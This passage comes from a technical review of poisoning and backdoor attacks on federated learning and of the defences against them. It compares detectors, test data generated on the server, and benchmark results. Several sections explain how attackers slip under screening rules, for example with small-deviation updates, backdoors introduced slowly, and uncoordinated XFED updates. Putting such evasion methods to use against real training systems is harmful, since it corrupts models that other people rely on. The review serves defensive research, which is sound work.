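Li and colleagues' detector works only if the public data resemble the clients' data. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) make a similar assumption explicit in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, which requires public data with examples of every class. They consider this realistic in fields such as health, where researchers maintain public data sets. The FEMNIST results are somewhat reassuring because each client had a different person's handwriting, but all the clients were learning the same 62 characters. As with FLTrust, a client could look abnormal if the server's set lacks its kind of data, while a set that covers every kind might be enough to train a good model without any clients.

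Raza and colleagues also object that it is hard to collect enough honest updates to train an autoencoder. They use a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the activations of a model trained on public data. The server then measures the share of a client's activations that fall outside the boundary and compares it with a limit based on the public data. Because this limit is fixed rather than set to each round's average, the server does not have to exclude any client when nobody attacks.

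The method also assumes that honest updates stay close to what the detector learned as training proceeds. Training the detector on parameters saved throughout a central run helps, whereas FREPD uses only the first five rounds. A threshold recalculated each round can tolerate some drift. If every error in the table rose by 10, the threshold would also rise by 10, and the server would exclude the same clients. If drift also made the errors of honest updates more varied, attackers would be harder to distinguish. Privacy noise, which Alonso and Alishahi (2024) study in *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, can cause a similar problem because an autoencoder cannot reconstruct random noise, so the errors of honest updates rise.

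The server could keep its baseline for normal updates up to date. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a defence that needs no trusted data and can build a rolling history from accepted updates that look low-risk. But attackers might gradually shift this history, as they could shift Barreno and colleagues' sphere.

The assumption that fails most clearly for a backdoor is that harmful updates must be large. Li and colleagues argue that they must be because averaging dilutes small changes. One attacker among 100 equally weighted clients does have to send a change of 10 to move a parameter by 0.1 in a single round. But if 20 of those clients are attackers and all take part in 50 rounds, each needs to send a change of only 0.01 per round, provided that honest clients do not push the parameter back. Honest clients are less likely to push back against a backdoor, since their data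 lack the trigger.

A detector that checks only a sample of the parameters can easily miss small changes. Suppose it samples 3,000 parameters, and honest clients' values vary randomly around the reconstructed values with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the error is the sum of squared differences, honest clients have errors of about 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. An attacker who shifts 30 of the sampled parameters by 0.01 adds only about 0.003 to their own error.

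An attacker's reconstruction error may even be lower than an honest client's. Tabassum and Wu plotted updates from a test in which 10% of clients were malicious, and the backdoored updates were more similar to each other than the honest ones were.

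## Testing client models on generated data

Reconstruction error shows whether an update looks normal, but the server mainly needs to know whether a client's model works. With labelled test data, it could test every client's model directly and exclude those that do badly. SecureFed does this with stand-in data, and a server that has no data can try to generate some.

Suppose the server generates 100 images, ten for each digit. Honest clients' models might classify about 95 of them correctly. A model that gives every image the same label gets ten right, and one trained on shifted labels, with every 0 labelled as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, gets almost none. The test can work even if the images don't look like handwriting, as long as honest models classify them more accurately than malicious ones.

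The test data usually come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which some attackers also use to make poisoned training data. According to *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), GAN training ends at an equilibrium where the discriminator can no longer distinguish the generator's examples from real ones. The generator can then produce examples without the discriminator. With a conditional GAN, the server can request a specific digit, such as a 7, so it knows the correct label when it tests the clients' models.

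An ordinary GAN needs real examples to train its discriminator, but the server has none. The defences below differ mainly in what they use instead.

### PDGAN and Fed-IIoT

Zhao, Chen and colleagues proposed the original version of this defence in *PDGAN* (2019). Their server uses a GAN to reconstruct training data from the clients' updates, then measures each client's accuracy on that data. If a client's accuracy is below a preset threshold, the server leaves that client's parameters out of the round. Most of the same group developed the idea further in *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (2022), which also removes clients according to their accuracy on generated "auditing data". The researchers tested both versions on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

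Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* that the later version of this approach still depends on auxiliary data to train the GAN. A server with suitable data could test the client models on it directly. Reconstructing training data from updates also undermines privacy, which is the reason for leaving the data on clients' devices. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* notes that attackers can use generators in the same way to recover private data, and that the server has to keep retraining the GAN because the data distribution drifts over the rounds.

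In *FED-IIoT*, Taheri, Shojafar and colleagues (2021) studied federated detection of Android malware on industrial devices. Two client-side attacks use GANs to produce poisoned data, and a server-side defence called A3GAN uses a GAN to keep anomalous updates out of the aggregation. In tests on three data sets, they report about 8% higher accuracy than the best existing methods. The same group designed the attacks and the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against attackers who use other methods.

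### A generator trained on the global model alone

Zafar and colleagues remove the need for real data by replacing the discriminator with the current global model. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends the global model w to ten clients, which train it on their own data.
2. Meanwhile, the server draws random noise z and a random label y, and the generator G turns them into an example G(z, y).
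3. The server adjusts G, but not w, until w usually assigns the requested labels.
4. It generates the same number of examples for every class and runs each returned client model on them. The client's score is its accuracy or its loss with the sign reversed.
5. It excludes clients with low scores and averages the rest.

In step 3, the server minimises

average of ℓ(w(G(z, y)), y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small if w gives the requested label a high probability. Nothing in this formula refers to real data. There is also no contest left between two networks, since only the generator learns.

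Step 5 has three versions. The server can accept clients that score above a fixed threshold, accept clients that score above the round's average, or sort the scores into two clusters and keep the cluster that contains the best client.

The score mainly measures agreement with the previous global model, w. Because the server trains the generator until w classifies the examples correctly, a client that returned w unchanged would get a nearly perfect score. An honest client that learned something new could score lower.

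Zafar and colleagues expect the generated examples to spread along the boundaries between classes, where poisoning does its damage. The formula does not favour this, because the loss is lowest for examples that w classifies very confidently, and these usually lie well inside a class. Stopping the training early may leave some examples closer to a boundary. If most lie well inside their classes, an attack that moves a boundary slightly would hardly change the attacker's score.

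### Results when clients have similar data

The tests used 100 clients and 200 rounds. Malicious clients sent random noise, reversed their updates and multiplied them by five, shifted all their labels by one class, or used an inner-product attack. Those that shifted labels also multiplied their updates by four, which makes the attack stronger but probably easier to detect than ordinary label flipping.

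With almost evenly distributed data and 30% of clients malicious, all three versions of the filter kept accuracy on MNIST at 99% under every attack. Accuracy fell to 10% or 11%, no better than guessing, with plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and two versions of Krum. On Fashion-MNIST, the filter kept accuracy at 88–89%, while accuracy with all the other rules fell to 10%.

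The random choice of clients helps to explain this gap. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten, at least six of the ten are malicious in about 4% of rounds, or about eight rounds in a run of 200. The median cannot withstand a malicious majority, and one such round may be enough to ruin the model. The trimmed mean dropped the three highest and three lowest values. Malicious clients outnumber the values dropped at each end when at least four of the ten are malicious, which happens in about 35% of rounds. The filter does not need an honest majority in any particular round because the generated examples come from the previous global model.

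The other rules did much better on CIFAR-10, where the median reached 83% against flipped labels and 72% against sign reversal. The two adaptive versions of the filter reached 87–88% under all four attacks. The fixed threshold reached only 56%, with or without an attack. Its perfect detection rate on this data set means very little, because it accepted only 3% of honest clients, or about one honest update every five rounds. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every data set.

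### Honest clients below the average

Like a threshold at the average reconstruction error, a threshold at the average score excludes honest clients even when nobody attacks. The table shows the share of honest clients that this version accepted when there were no attackers.

| Data split | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 100 (almost even) | 79% | 74% | 60% |
| α = 10 | 80% | 72% | 59% |
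| α = 1 | 83% | 62% | 57% |
| α = 0.1 (very uneven) | 61% | 36% | 57% |

Attackers with very low scores pull the average down, so the server accepts more of the honest clients. On CIFAR-10, with data distributed almost evenly across clients and 30% of clients malicious, it accepted 96% of honest clients, compared with 60% when nobody attacked.

Excluding honest updates does little harm if the remaining clients have similar data, and accuracy without an attack was as high as with plain averaging. It does much more harm if the excluded clients hold data that nobody else has. Suppose a client has pictures of only two of the ten kinds of clothing. After ten passes over its data, its model may assign almost everything to those two classes, so it gets at most about 20% of a balanced test set right. A model ruined by an attacker gets about 10%, so the filter has only a small difference in accuracy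 to distinguish clients with rare data from attackers.

### Results when clients have very different data

The next table shows accuracy with the most uneven split, α = 0.1. In every column except "no attack", 30% of clients were malicious. "Average score" and "two clusters" are the two adaptive versions of the filter.

| Data set and rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Sign reversal | Inner product |
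|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median | 98% | 10% | 96% | 10% | 10% |
| MNIST, average score | 98% | 91% | 11% | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST, two clusters | 98% | 96% | 11% | 98% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 83% | 10% | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, average score | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two clusters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 70% | 12% | 42% | 19% | 10% |
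| CIFAR-10, average score | 71% | 67% | 62% | 41% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, two clusters | 73% | 68% | 49% | 24% | 66% |

On Fashion-MNIST, both adaptive versions failed even without an attacker, although plain averaging reached 85%. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says the method performs competitively without attackers on all three data sets, whether client data are even or uneven. The fixed threshold did not fail completely, but it reached only 33%.

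A plausible explanation is that the filter locks in an early mistake. If the server accepts only a few clients in an early round, and their data are mostly shoes, the new global model may label everything as a shoe. The generator then cannot easily produce examples that this model recognises as shirts or bags, so models with the same fault are more likely to pass the next test. The results fit this explanation, since most runs on Fashion-MNIST ended at exactly 10% accuracy, while one with the inner-product attack ended at 83%. An attack should not improve the model, so chance early in training probably decided the outcome.

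The version with the average score failed on MNIST for a different reason. It detected 88% of the clients that flipped labels, but the 12% it missed sent updates multiplied by four. With three malicious clients in an average round, about one such update got through every three rounds. The median limits the effect of large values and kept accuracy at 96%.

Both adaptive versions did better on CIFAR-10. Under three of the four attacks, the average-score version was at least nine points more accurate than any rule that does not use generated data. Against flipped labels, it led by only two points. With the less extreme split of α = 1, the adaptive versions worked well on all three data sets, so the collapse on Fashion-MNIST may happen only when clients hold very few classes.

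Zafar and colleagues also argue that generated data avoid the error limits that apply to robust aggregation, but such data cannot avoid the limit that Allouah and colleagues proved for clients with conflicting data. Their proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical updates but different clients are honest. The server computes the generated examples from those updates, so the examples are the same in both situations and cannot help the server tell which clients are honest.

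### SafeFL: one test set from the model's history

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) build the test set only once. Their defence, SafeFL, starts by saving the global model after each of the first 25 or 30 rounds. During these rounds, it protects the model by clustering the clients' updates and averaging only the largest cluster.

The server then creates 100 artificial examples that have the same effect on training as the clients' real data. It begins with arbitrary examples and repeats four steps several thousand times:

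1. Pick a saved global model w_s at random.
2. Train a copy of it on the artificial examples for 15 steps, which gives a model ŵ.
3. Measure the squared distance ‖ŵ − w_{s+15}‖² to the global model saved 15 rounds later.
4. Change the features and labels of the examples slightly to reduce this distance.

If one parameter rose from 4.0 to 5.5 over those 15 rounds and the examples move it only to 4.9, step 4 changes the examples so that they move it further. The method optimises the examples directly, without a generator network.

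From then on, the server computes the loss of every client's model on the 100 examples. One version of SafeFL keeps the clients whose loss is no higher than the median. The other version groups the losses into clusters and keeps the clients in the largest one.

The clustering version classified at least 94% of clients correctly under six attacks on five data sets, with 30% of clients malicious. When clients had data from only three of CIFAR-10's ten classes, it classified 92–99% of them correctly. When the server picked only 20% of clients per round, the figure was 92–100%.

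These results depend heavily on the choice of clustering methods. On CIFAR-10, the chosen combination classified 95–100% of clients correctly, while three other combinations ranged from 70% to 98%. Dou and colleagues compared the combinations on the same attacks they used to evaluate the defence. A defender facing an unknown attack could not choose a combination this way.

The results for the median version cannot be right as described. A rule that keeps clients up to the median rejects about half of them in every round, as Dou and colleagues explain. If nobody attacks, it should classify about 50% of clients correctly, but the reported figures are 92–99%. With 30 malicious clients among 100, it has to reject at least 20 honest ones, which limits its accuracy to about 80%, but the reported figures are 87–100%. Either the experiments used a different rule or the table contains errors, so the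 table's other results may also be unreliable.

### FedFG: generated features instead of images

In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), the clients train the generators. Each client splits its network into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. The client keeps the extractor on its device and sends the server the classifier and a generator that imitates the extractor's output for each class. The generated test examples are therefore lists of features, not images.

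The generators use flow matching, which learns how to move random noise gradually towards real data. For a noise value h₀ and a real feature h₁, the point reached at time t on a straight path between them is

h_t = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

and the velocity along this path is h₁ − h₀. If the noise value is 2 and the feature is 6, the point at t = 0.25 is 3 and the velocity is 4. A network learns to predict the velocity from the current point, the time and the label. To generate new features, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. This avoids the unstable contest between two networks in a GAN.

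The server averages the clients' generators, uses the averaged generator to produce labelled features, and runs every client's classifier on them. It then excludes a client for either of two reasons.

The first is low accuracy. The server divides each client's accuracy by the sum of all N clients' accuracies and excludes any client whose result is below 1/(2N). A client therefore needs at least half the average accuracy to stay in. If the average is 90%, the minimum is 45%, so an honest client slightly below average is not excluded.

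The server also excludes clients whose predictions are unusually far from everyone else's. For each client, it calculates the average distance o between its predicted probabilities and those of the other clients. The limit is

median of o + 3 × 1.4826 × (median distance of the o values from their median).

Suppose seven honest clients have values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14, and three attackers have 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45. The median is 0.13, and the median distance from it is 0.015. This gives a limit of about 0.20, so the server excludes the three attackers. Extreme values barely affect this limit, unlike one based on the average.

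The server then averages the remaining classifiers and generators, giving more weight to clients with higher accuracy. The design also makes clients' images harder to recover. When Wang and colleagues tried two attacks that reconstruct training images from shared parameters, the results looked almost like random noise. But the server must still see each client's classifier and generator separately, so the test would not work with plain secure aggregation.

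### When the source of the test is poisoned

All these defences generate their test data from something that malicious clients can influence. Suppose the global model has learned to label some dogs as cats. When the server requests a cat, the generator may produce an example with the features of a dog, because the model labels it a cat. An honest client that classifies the example as a dog is marked wrong, while an attacker who trains on the same wrong labels is marked correct. The filter may then exclude honest clients and keep malicious ones.

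The filter by Zafar and colleagues is the most exposed because it trains its generator on the latest global model in every round. It is also weak at the start, because the initial model has random parameters and so labels the generated examples arbitrarily. An honest client's model is unlikely to reproduce those labels after training on real data.

Wang and colleagues retested this filter with ten clients. The attacks began at round 20 of 100, when the global model was still clean. In one attack, MPAF, fake clients send scaled-up updates that pull the global model towards a bad model chosen in advance. The table shows accuracy when data is evenly distributed and 30% of clients are malicious.

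| Data set and rule | Sign reversal | Inner product | MPAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median | 81.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| MNIST, filter by Zafar and colleagues | 94.3% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| MNIST, FedFG | 94.7% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 28.4% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10, filter by Zafar and colleagues | 51.5% | 31.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FedFG | 52.3% | 56.3% | 55.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse under MPAF to the filter's dependence on an unpoisoned global model. That would explain why the filter could not recover, but not why it accepted the first malicious updates, when the model was still clean. A competitor also ran these tests. The filter had similar trouble when other attacks began in the first round, as expected if it has no clean model to learn from.

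SafeFL is less exposed later in training, because poisoning the global model no longer changes the server's 100 examples once they are built. But the quality of those examples is limited by the first 25 or 30 rounds, when the defence relies on honest clients forming the largest cluster. An attack that gets past the clustering in those rounds could corrupt the test set for the rest of training. In the main tests, the attackers were active in every round, including the early ones, so the clustering apparently worked well enough against the attacks Dou and colleagues chose.

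FedFG has the same problem at a different step. Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier filter for trusting the global model, but their own server averages all clients' generators before it excludes anyone. A single client can move a weighted average as far as it likes, so one attacker could make the generated features meaningless. All the classifiers might then have similarly low accuracy, and the accuracy check would exclude nobody. The comparison of predictions could still work, but it relies on an honest majority.

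FedFG partly limits this risk by giving less weight to clients that had low accuracy in the previous round. It cannot do so in the first round, and a client that behaves well for a while keeps a normal weight. When attacks began in the first round, FedFG failed in one tested case, where 30% of clients used sign reversal and the digits were unevenly distributed, but it remained accurate in the others.

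The paper's convergence proof assumes that in each round the server correctly identifies all the honest clients with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual convergence rate follows only if δ approaches zero, so the proof assumes that the filter works rather than showing it.

FedFG's main advantage over other defences was that it rarely failed badly, though it was not always the most accurate. On unevenly distributed digits with 20% of clients malicious, the filter by Zafar and colleagues reached 91.8% accuracy under sign reversal and 91.9% under the inner-product attack, compared with 90.2% and 90.5% for FedFG.

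### What the tests cost

The three designs add computation in different places. The filter by Zafar and colleagues leaves the clients' training unchanged, but the server has to retrain its generator every round. This retraining took the most steps in the early rounds and fewer as the global model settled, though the number stayed high for longer when client data were uneven. Zafar and colleagues report training steps, not running time, so the filter's running time is hard to compare with that of simpler rules. The server can at least retrain the generator while it waits for the clients.

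SafeFL does most of its extra computation once, and Dou and colleagues found that it took only modestly longer to run in total than plain averaging. It needed up to 22.4 GB of additional storage, which is little for a data centre. Using fewer artificial examples would reduce the computation but make the test less accurate. Under an attack that mixed two methods, the clustering version classified 98% of clients correctly with 150 examples but only 72% with ten.

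FedFG is the most demanding for clients because each must train a second network and upload it every round. This may be acceptable for ten hospitals but is harder to justify for phones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation and communication may be a problem with many clients.

### Backdoors and attackers who know the test

Neither Zafar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack. A test on generated data is badly suited to finding a backdoor, because a backdoored model can behave normally on every example without the trigger. The server does not know the trigger, so the generated data is unlikely to contain it. Reject On Negative Impact failed against focused attacks on spam filters for much the same reason.

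In the main backdoor tests, SafeFL's clustering version kept the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label at 6% or less. The malicious clients in these tests also scaled up their models, which can raise the loss on ordinary examples, so the scaling may have revealed them. A backdoor installed slowly with small updates would be a harder test. However, SafeFL also detected three more advanced backdoor attacks, and it classified at least 95% of clients correctly under one designed to survive later training, so scaling may not fully explain its results.

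There is even less evidence on adaptive attackers. Zafar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, but they test four standard attacks and leave adaptive ones to future work, as do Wang and colleagues. Dou and colleagues include an attack based on a general method from 2021, in which the attacker knows every client's model and the server's rule. Against this attack, the clustering version of SafeFL still classified 94–97% of clients correctly.

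A more direct attack would target the generated examples. The server sends the global model to every participating client, including malicious ones, so an attacker could train a similar generator and produce similar examples. It could then train its own model to classify these correctly but misclassify real images. This should be easier the less the generated examples resemble real ones. Against SafeFL, an attacker present from the first round could save the same global models and build its own version of the 100 examples.

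## How attackers adapt to update screening, and what fair tests show

Every screening rule has to allow some variation among honest clients, and attackers can hide within that variation. Suppose honest updates to one parameter average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 12 of 50 clients are malicious. If each of the 12 sends 0.015, their updates don't look odd, since about 7% of honest clients send a higher value. Together they still move the overall average by 12/50 × 0.015 = 0.0036.

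Deviations in honest clients' updates point in both directions and mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas the attackers' bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Shift from the attackers | Typical random shift from honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.012 |
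| 400 | 1.44 | 0.025 |

Training usually counteracts this drift. If honest clients correct 10% of the displacement in each round, and the attackers keep their updates 0.015 above the honest average, the parameter settles at 0.036, where the correction equals the bias. The attack therefore works best in directions where honest data correct the model only weakly.

### The small-deviation attack

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle. The attackers train honestly on their own data, estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from the results, and then all send

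μ + zσ.

The attackers choose the largest z that lets them control the median. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, they need two honest clients to lie even further out than they do. The sorted values are then 24 honest, 24 malicious and two honest, so the median is the attackers' value. Baruch and colleagues calculate z = 1.75 by treating two clients in 50 as the tail of a bell curve. But those two must come from the 26 honest clients, and two in 26 gives a z of about 1.43.

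The same updates can defeat Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. Suppose ten of 51 clients are malicious, z is 1, and all d parameters vary independently. In units of dσ², the squared distance is about 2 between two honest updates, 1 + z² = 2 between a malicious and an honest one, and 0 between two malicious ones. Krum scores each client by adding up its 39 smallest squared distances. An honest client scores about 78, but a malicious one scores about 60 because nine of its distances are zero, so Krum selects a malicious update.

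Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and z = 1. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. The attack reduced it by a relative 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan (a combination of Krum and the trimmed mean) and 45% with the trimmed mean. The relative drop was only 28% with plain averaging, which dilutes the malicious updates instead of selecting them. Averaging still doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can have one client send a huge update while the rest apply the small deviation.

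A backdoor needed even smaller changes. With z = 0.2 and 24% of clients malicious, the trigger worked on 81–95% of CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, but on 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 51.9–55.6% under those robust rules.

### Attacks that search for the limit

The small-deviation attack uses the same z whatever the server does. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, fit the attack to the aggregation rule. For each parameter j, the attacker estimates the direction sⱼ, +1 or −1, in which the model would move without an attack. The malicious updates should then

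maximise Σ sⱼ (wⱼ − w′ⱼ),

where w is the next global model without the attack and w′ is the one with it. Against Krum, the malicious clients send the current global model minus λs. The attacker simulates Krum and searches for a large λ at which it still adopts the malicious model. If no λ works, the attacker adds more copies.

On MNIST, this attack raised the error of a neural network trained with Krum from 11% to 75%. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all have mathematical guarantees, but Fang and colleagues point out that these ignore constant factors, so the error can be large in practice. An attack designed for one rule also worked against others to varying degrees, so the attacker does not always need to know which rule the server uses.

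Fang and colleagues adapted the Reject On Negative Impact defence to client models. The server removes the models that most increase the error or the loss on a validation set. The loss-based version worked better, but it stopped only the attack designed for the trimmed mean, not the one designed for Krum.

Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks from 2021, need no knowledge of the rule. The malicious update is a + γp, where a is the average honest update and p is a harmful direction, such as the opposite of a. The attacker makes γ as large as one of these limits allows:

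- Under Min-Max, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- Under Min-Sum, its squared distances to all honest updates may add up to no more than the highest such total for an honest update.

Suppose four honest clients change a parameter by 1, 2, 2 and 3. Under both Min-Max and Min-Sum, the attacker can go no lower than 1, the lowest honest value. If a fifth honest client with unusual data sends 7, the honest average rises from 2 to 3. The Min-Max limit stays at 1, but Min-Sum now allows −1, even though every honest change is positive. Uneven client data can therefore let attackers send updates further from the honest average.

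Both limits restrict only the overall distance. If updates have 10,000 parameters that vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, a typical honest update lies about 100σ from the average, because many small differences add up. An attacker can put the whole 100σ into the most harmful direction, where honest updates vary by only about σ.

### XFED: attackers who do not communicate

The attacks so far assume that malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, remove this assumption. Each compromised client knows only its own data and the global models it has received. It computes an honest update u and sends

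u + μψ,

where ψ is a direction of length 1, usually the opposite of u, and μ sets the size of the deviation.

The client estimates a safe μ from past changes in the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median distance from that median. If a parameter changed by 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 in five rounds, the result is 0.02 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.06. The results for all parameters form a vector, and μ is its length. If u is the change in the client's parameters and ‖u‖ is its length, the attack amounts to multiplying u by 1 − μ/‖u‖. When μ exceeds ‖u‖, this reverses the sign of the update and gives it a chosen size. Clients with similar data have similar honest updates, so the attackers all push in roughly the same direction without communicating.

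The table shows how much each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 20% of the 50 clients were malicious. Mouri and colleagues did not test Fang and colleagues' attack against the last three defences.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Small deviation | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang and colleagues | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 38.9 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
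| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| FoolsGold | 85.2% | 10.9 | 11.5 | 12.7 | – | 53.6 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 62.2 | 28.4 | 28.2 | – | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 | – | 8.8 |

XFED did about as much damage as the best coordinated attack in most comparisons, and far more against FoolsGold. The paper's claim that XFED was 2.29 to 14.1 times as damaging as other attacks on MNIST is too broad. Against median aggregation, XFED lowered accuracy on MNIST by 12.2 points, compared with 12.5 for Min-Sum and 14.3 for the attack by Fang and colleagues.

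FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from trusted data, was the only defence that held up well against every attack, but it depends heavily on those data. When Mouri and colleagues made the classes in the trusted set much less balanced, accuracy on a dataset of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

Attackers could choose μ more precisely if they knew which updates the server had rejected. Lesaignoux and colleagues give this as a reason for hiding the server's rejections in their protocol.

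### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that we can learn little about large production systems from tests like these. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They think an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or the updates of at most 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts. Two of the four authors work at Google, so they know such systems well but also have an interest in the answer.

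Their case rests largely on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their software. Buying 25% of a billion phones would cost more than $6 billion, while buying 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. An attacker who hijacked other people's phones would have to hide from anti-malware services and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with that much access could instead steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of phones, but could probably control the server too.

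Shejwalkar and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 or 50 per round. One of the defences was norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a limit τ to length τ. When the share of malicious clients was one they consider realistic, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point with norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two defences.

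The share of malicious clients matters so much because the drift they cause can add up over many rounds. If norm bounding limits each update to norm τ, a malicious share ε can push the model by at most ετ in an average round. Over 5,000 rounds, that limit adds up to 5τ if ε is 0.1% and 1,000τ if ε is 20%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In the paper's introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowers accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in its results section the loss is about two percentage points.

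The measure of damage also favours averaging, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. The attack on plain averaging multiplies an update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰, so one malicious client can destroy the model in a single round. With three malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 picked per round, about 89% of 500-round runs include at least one malicious update. In those runs, the highest accuracy may come from a round before the model collapsed. This measure is fair only if the server notices the collapse and returns to a saved model.

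The collapse would come sooner with larger rounds. Production systems can use up to 5,000 clients per round, according to the same paper. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 39% of rounds that size would include an attacker, compared with 0.5% of rounds with 50 clients. Even norm bounding, a simple limit on the length of updates, prevents the collapse, so the case for it is much stronger than for plain averaging.

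### Replies to the argument from scale

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that averaging is enough. They argue that malware could spread through malicious apps or compromised software updates and then poison training on each phone separately. There would be no command server to find, and the attack would continue even if some phones were cleaned. The attacker would not have to coordinate the phones, but would still have to infect them, avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with the app.

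Their experiments do not settle the dispute, because they used malicious shares of 1% to 30%, far above 0.01%, and did not test norm bounding on its own. Their largest simulation had 50,000 clients, of which the server picked 500 per round. In that simulation, XFED caused a loss of 68.0 points with FLAME and 1.8 with FLTrust, but a 20% malicious share means 10,000 compromised devices.

Other researchers suggest simulating fake clients on ordinary computers, which is much cheaper than compromising phones. This works only if the server cannot tell a simulated phone from a real one. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the server can tell them apart, and say that an operator who cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning.

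The argument from scale does not apply to a group of ten hospitals, where a single dishonest member makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely in such groups. Mouri and colleagues also consider it extremely difficult to break into several such organisations, although most of their tests use groups of this kind in which 20% of the clients are malicious.

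The results also do not cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite leading defences, although similar indiscriminate attacks have little effect.

### A benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences

Researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks, in conditions they choose themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in a common framework, for a total of 2,040 combinations. They used two data sets, even and uneven distributions of data across clients, and two training methods, in which clients take either one step per round or several.

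The tests used the same network for each data set and the same batch size, optimiser and standard learning rate, although some defences needed a lower rate when client data were uneven. Every client took part in every round. In some setups 24 of 50 clients were malicious, and in others four of 20. The settings of each attack and defence followed the original papers as closely as possible.

The table averages the results over attacks, training methods, and even and uneven client data. The data-poisoning group is mostly backdoors, some of which also scale the updates. Without an attack, average accuracy across the defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

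| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of data poisoning, MNIST | Success of data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
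| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | failed to run | 47.9% | failed to run |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

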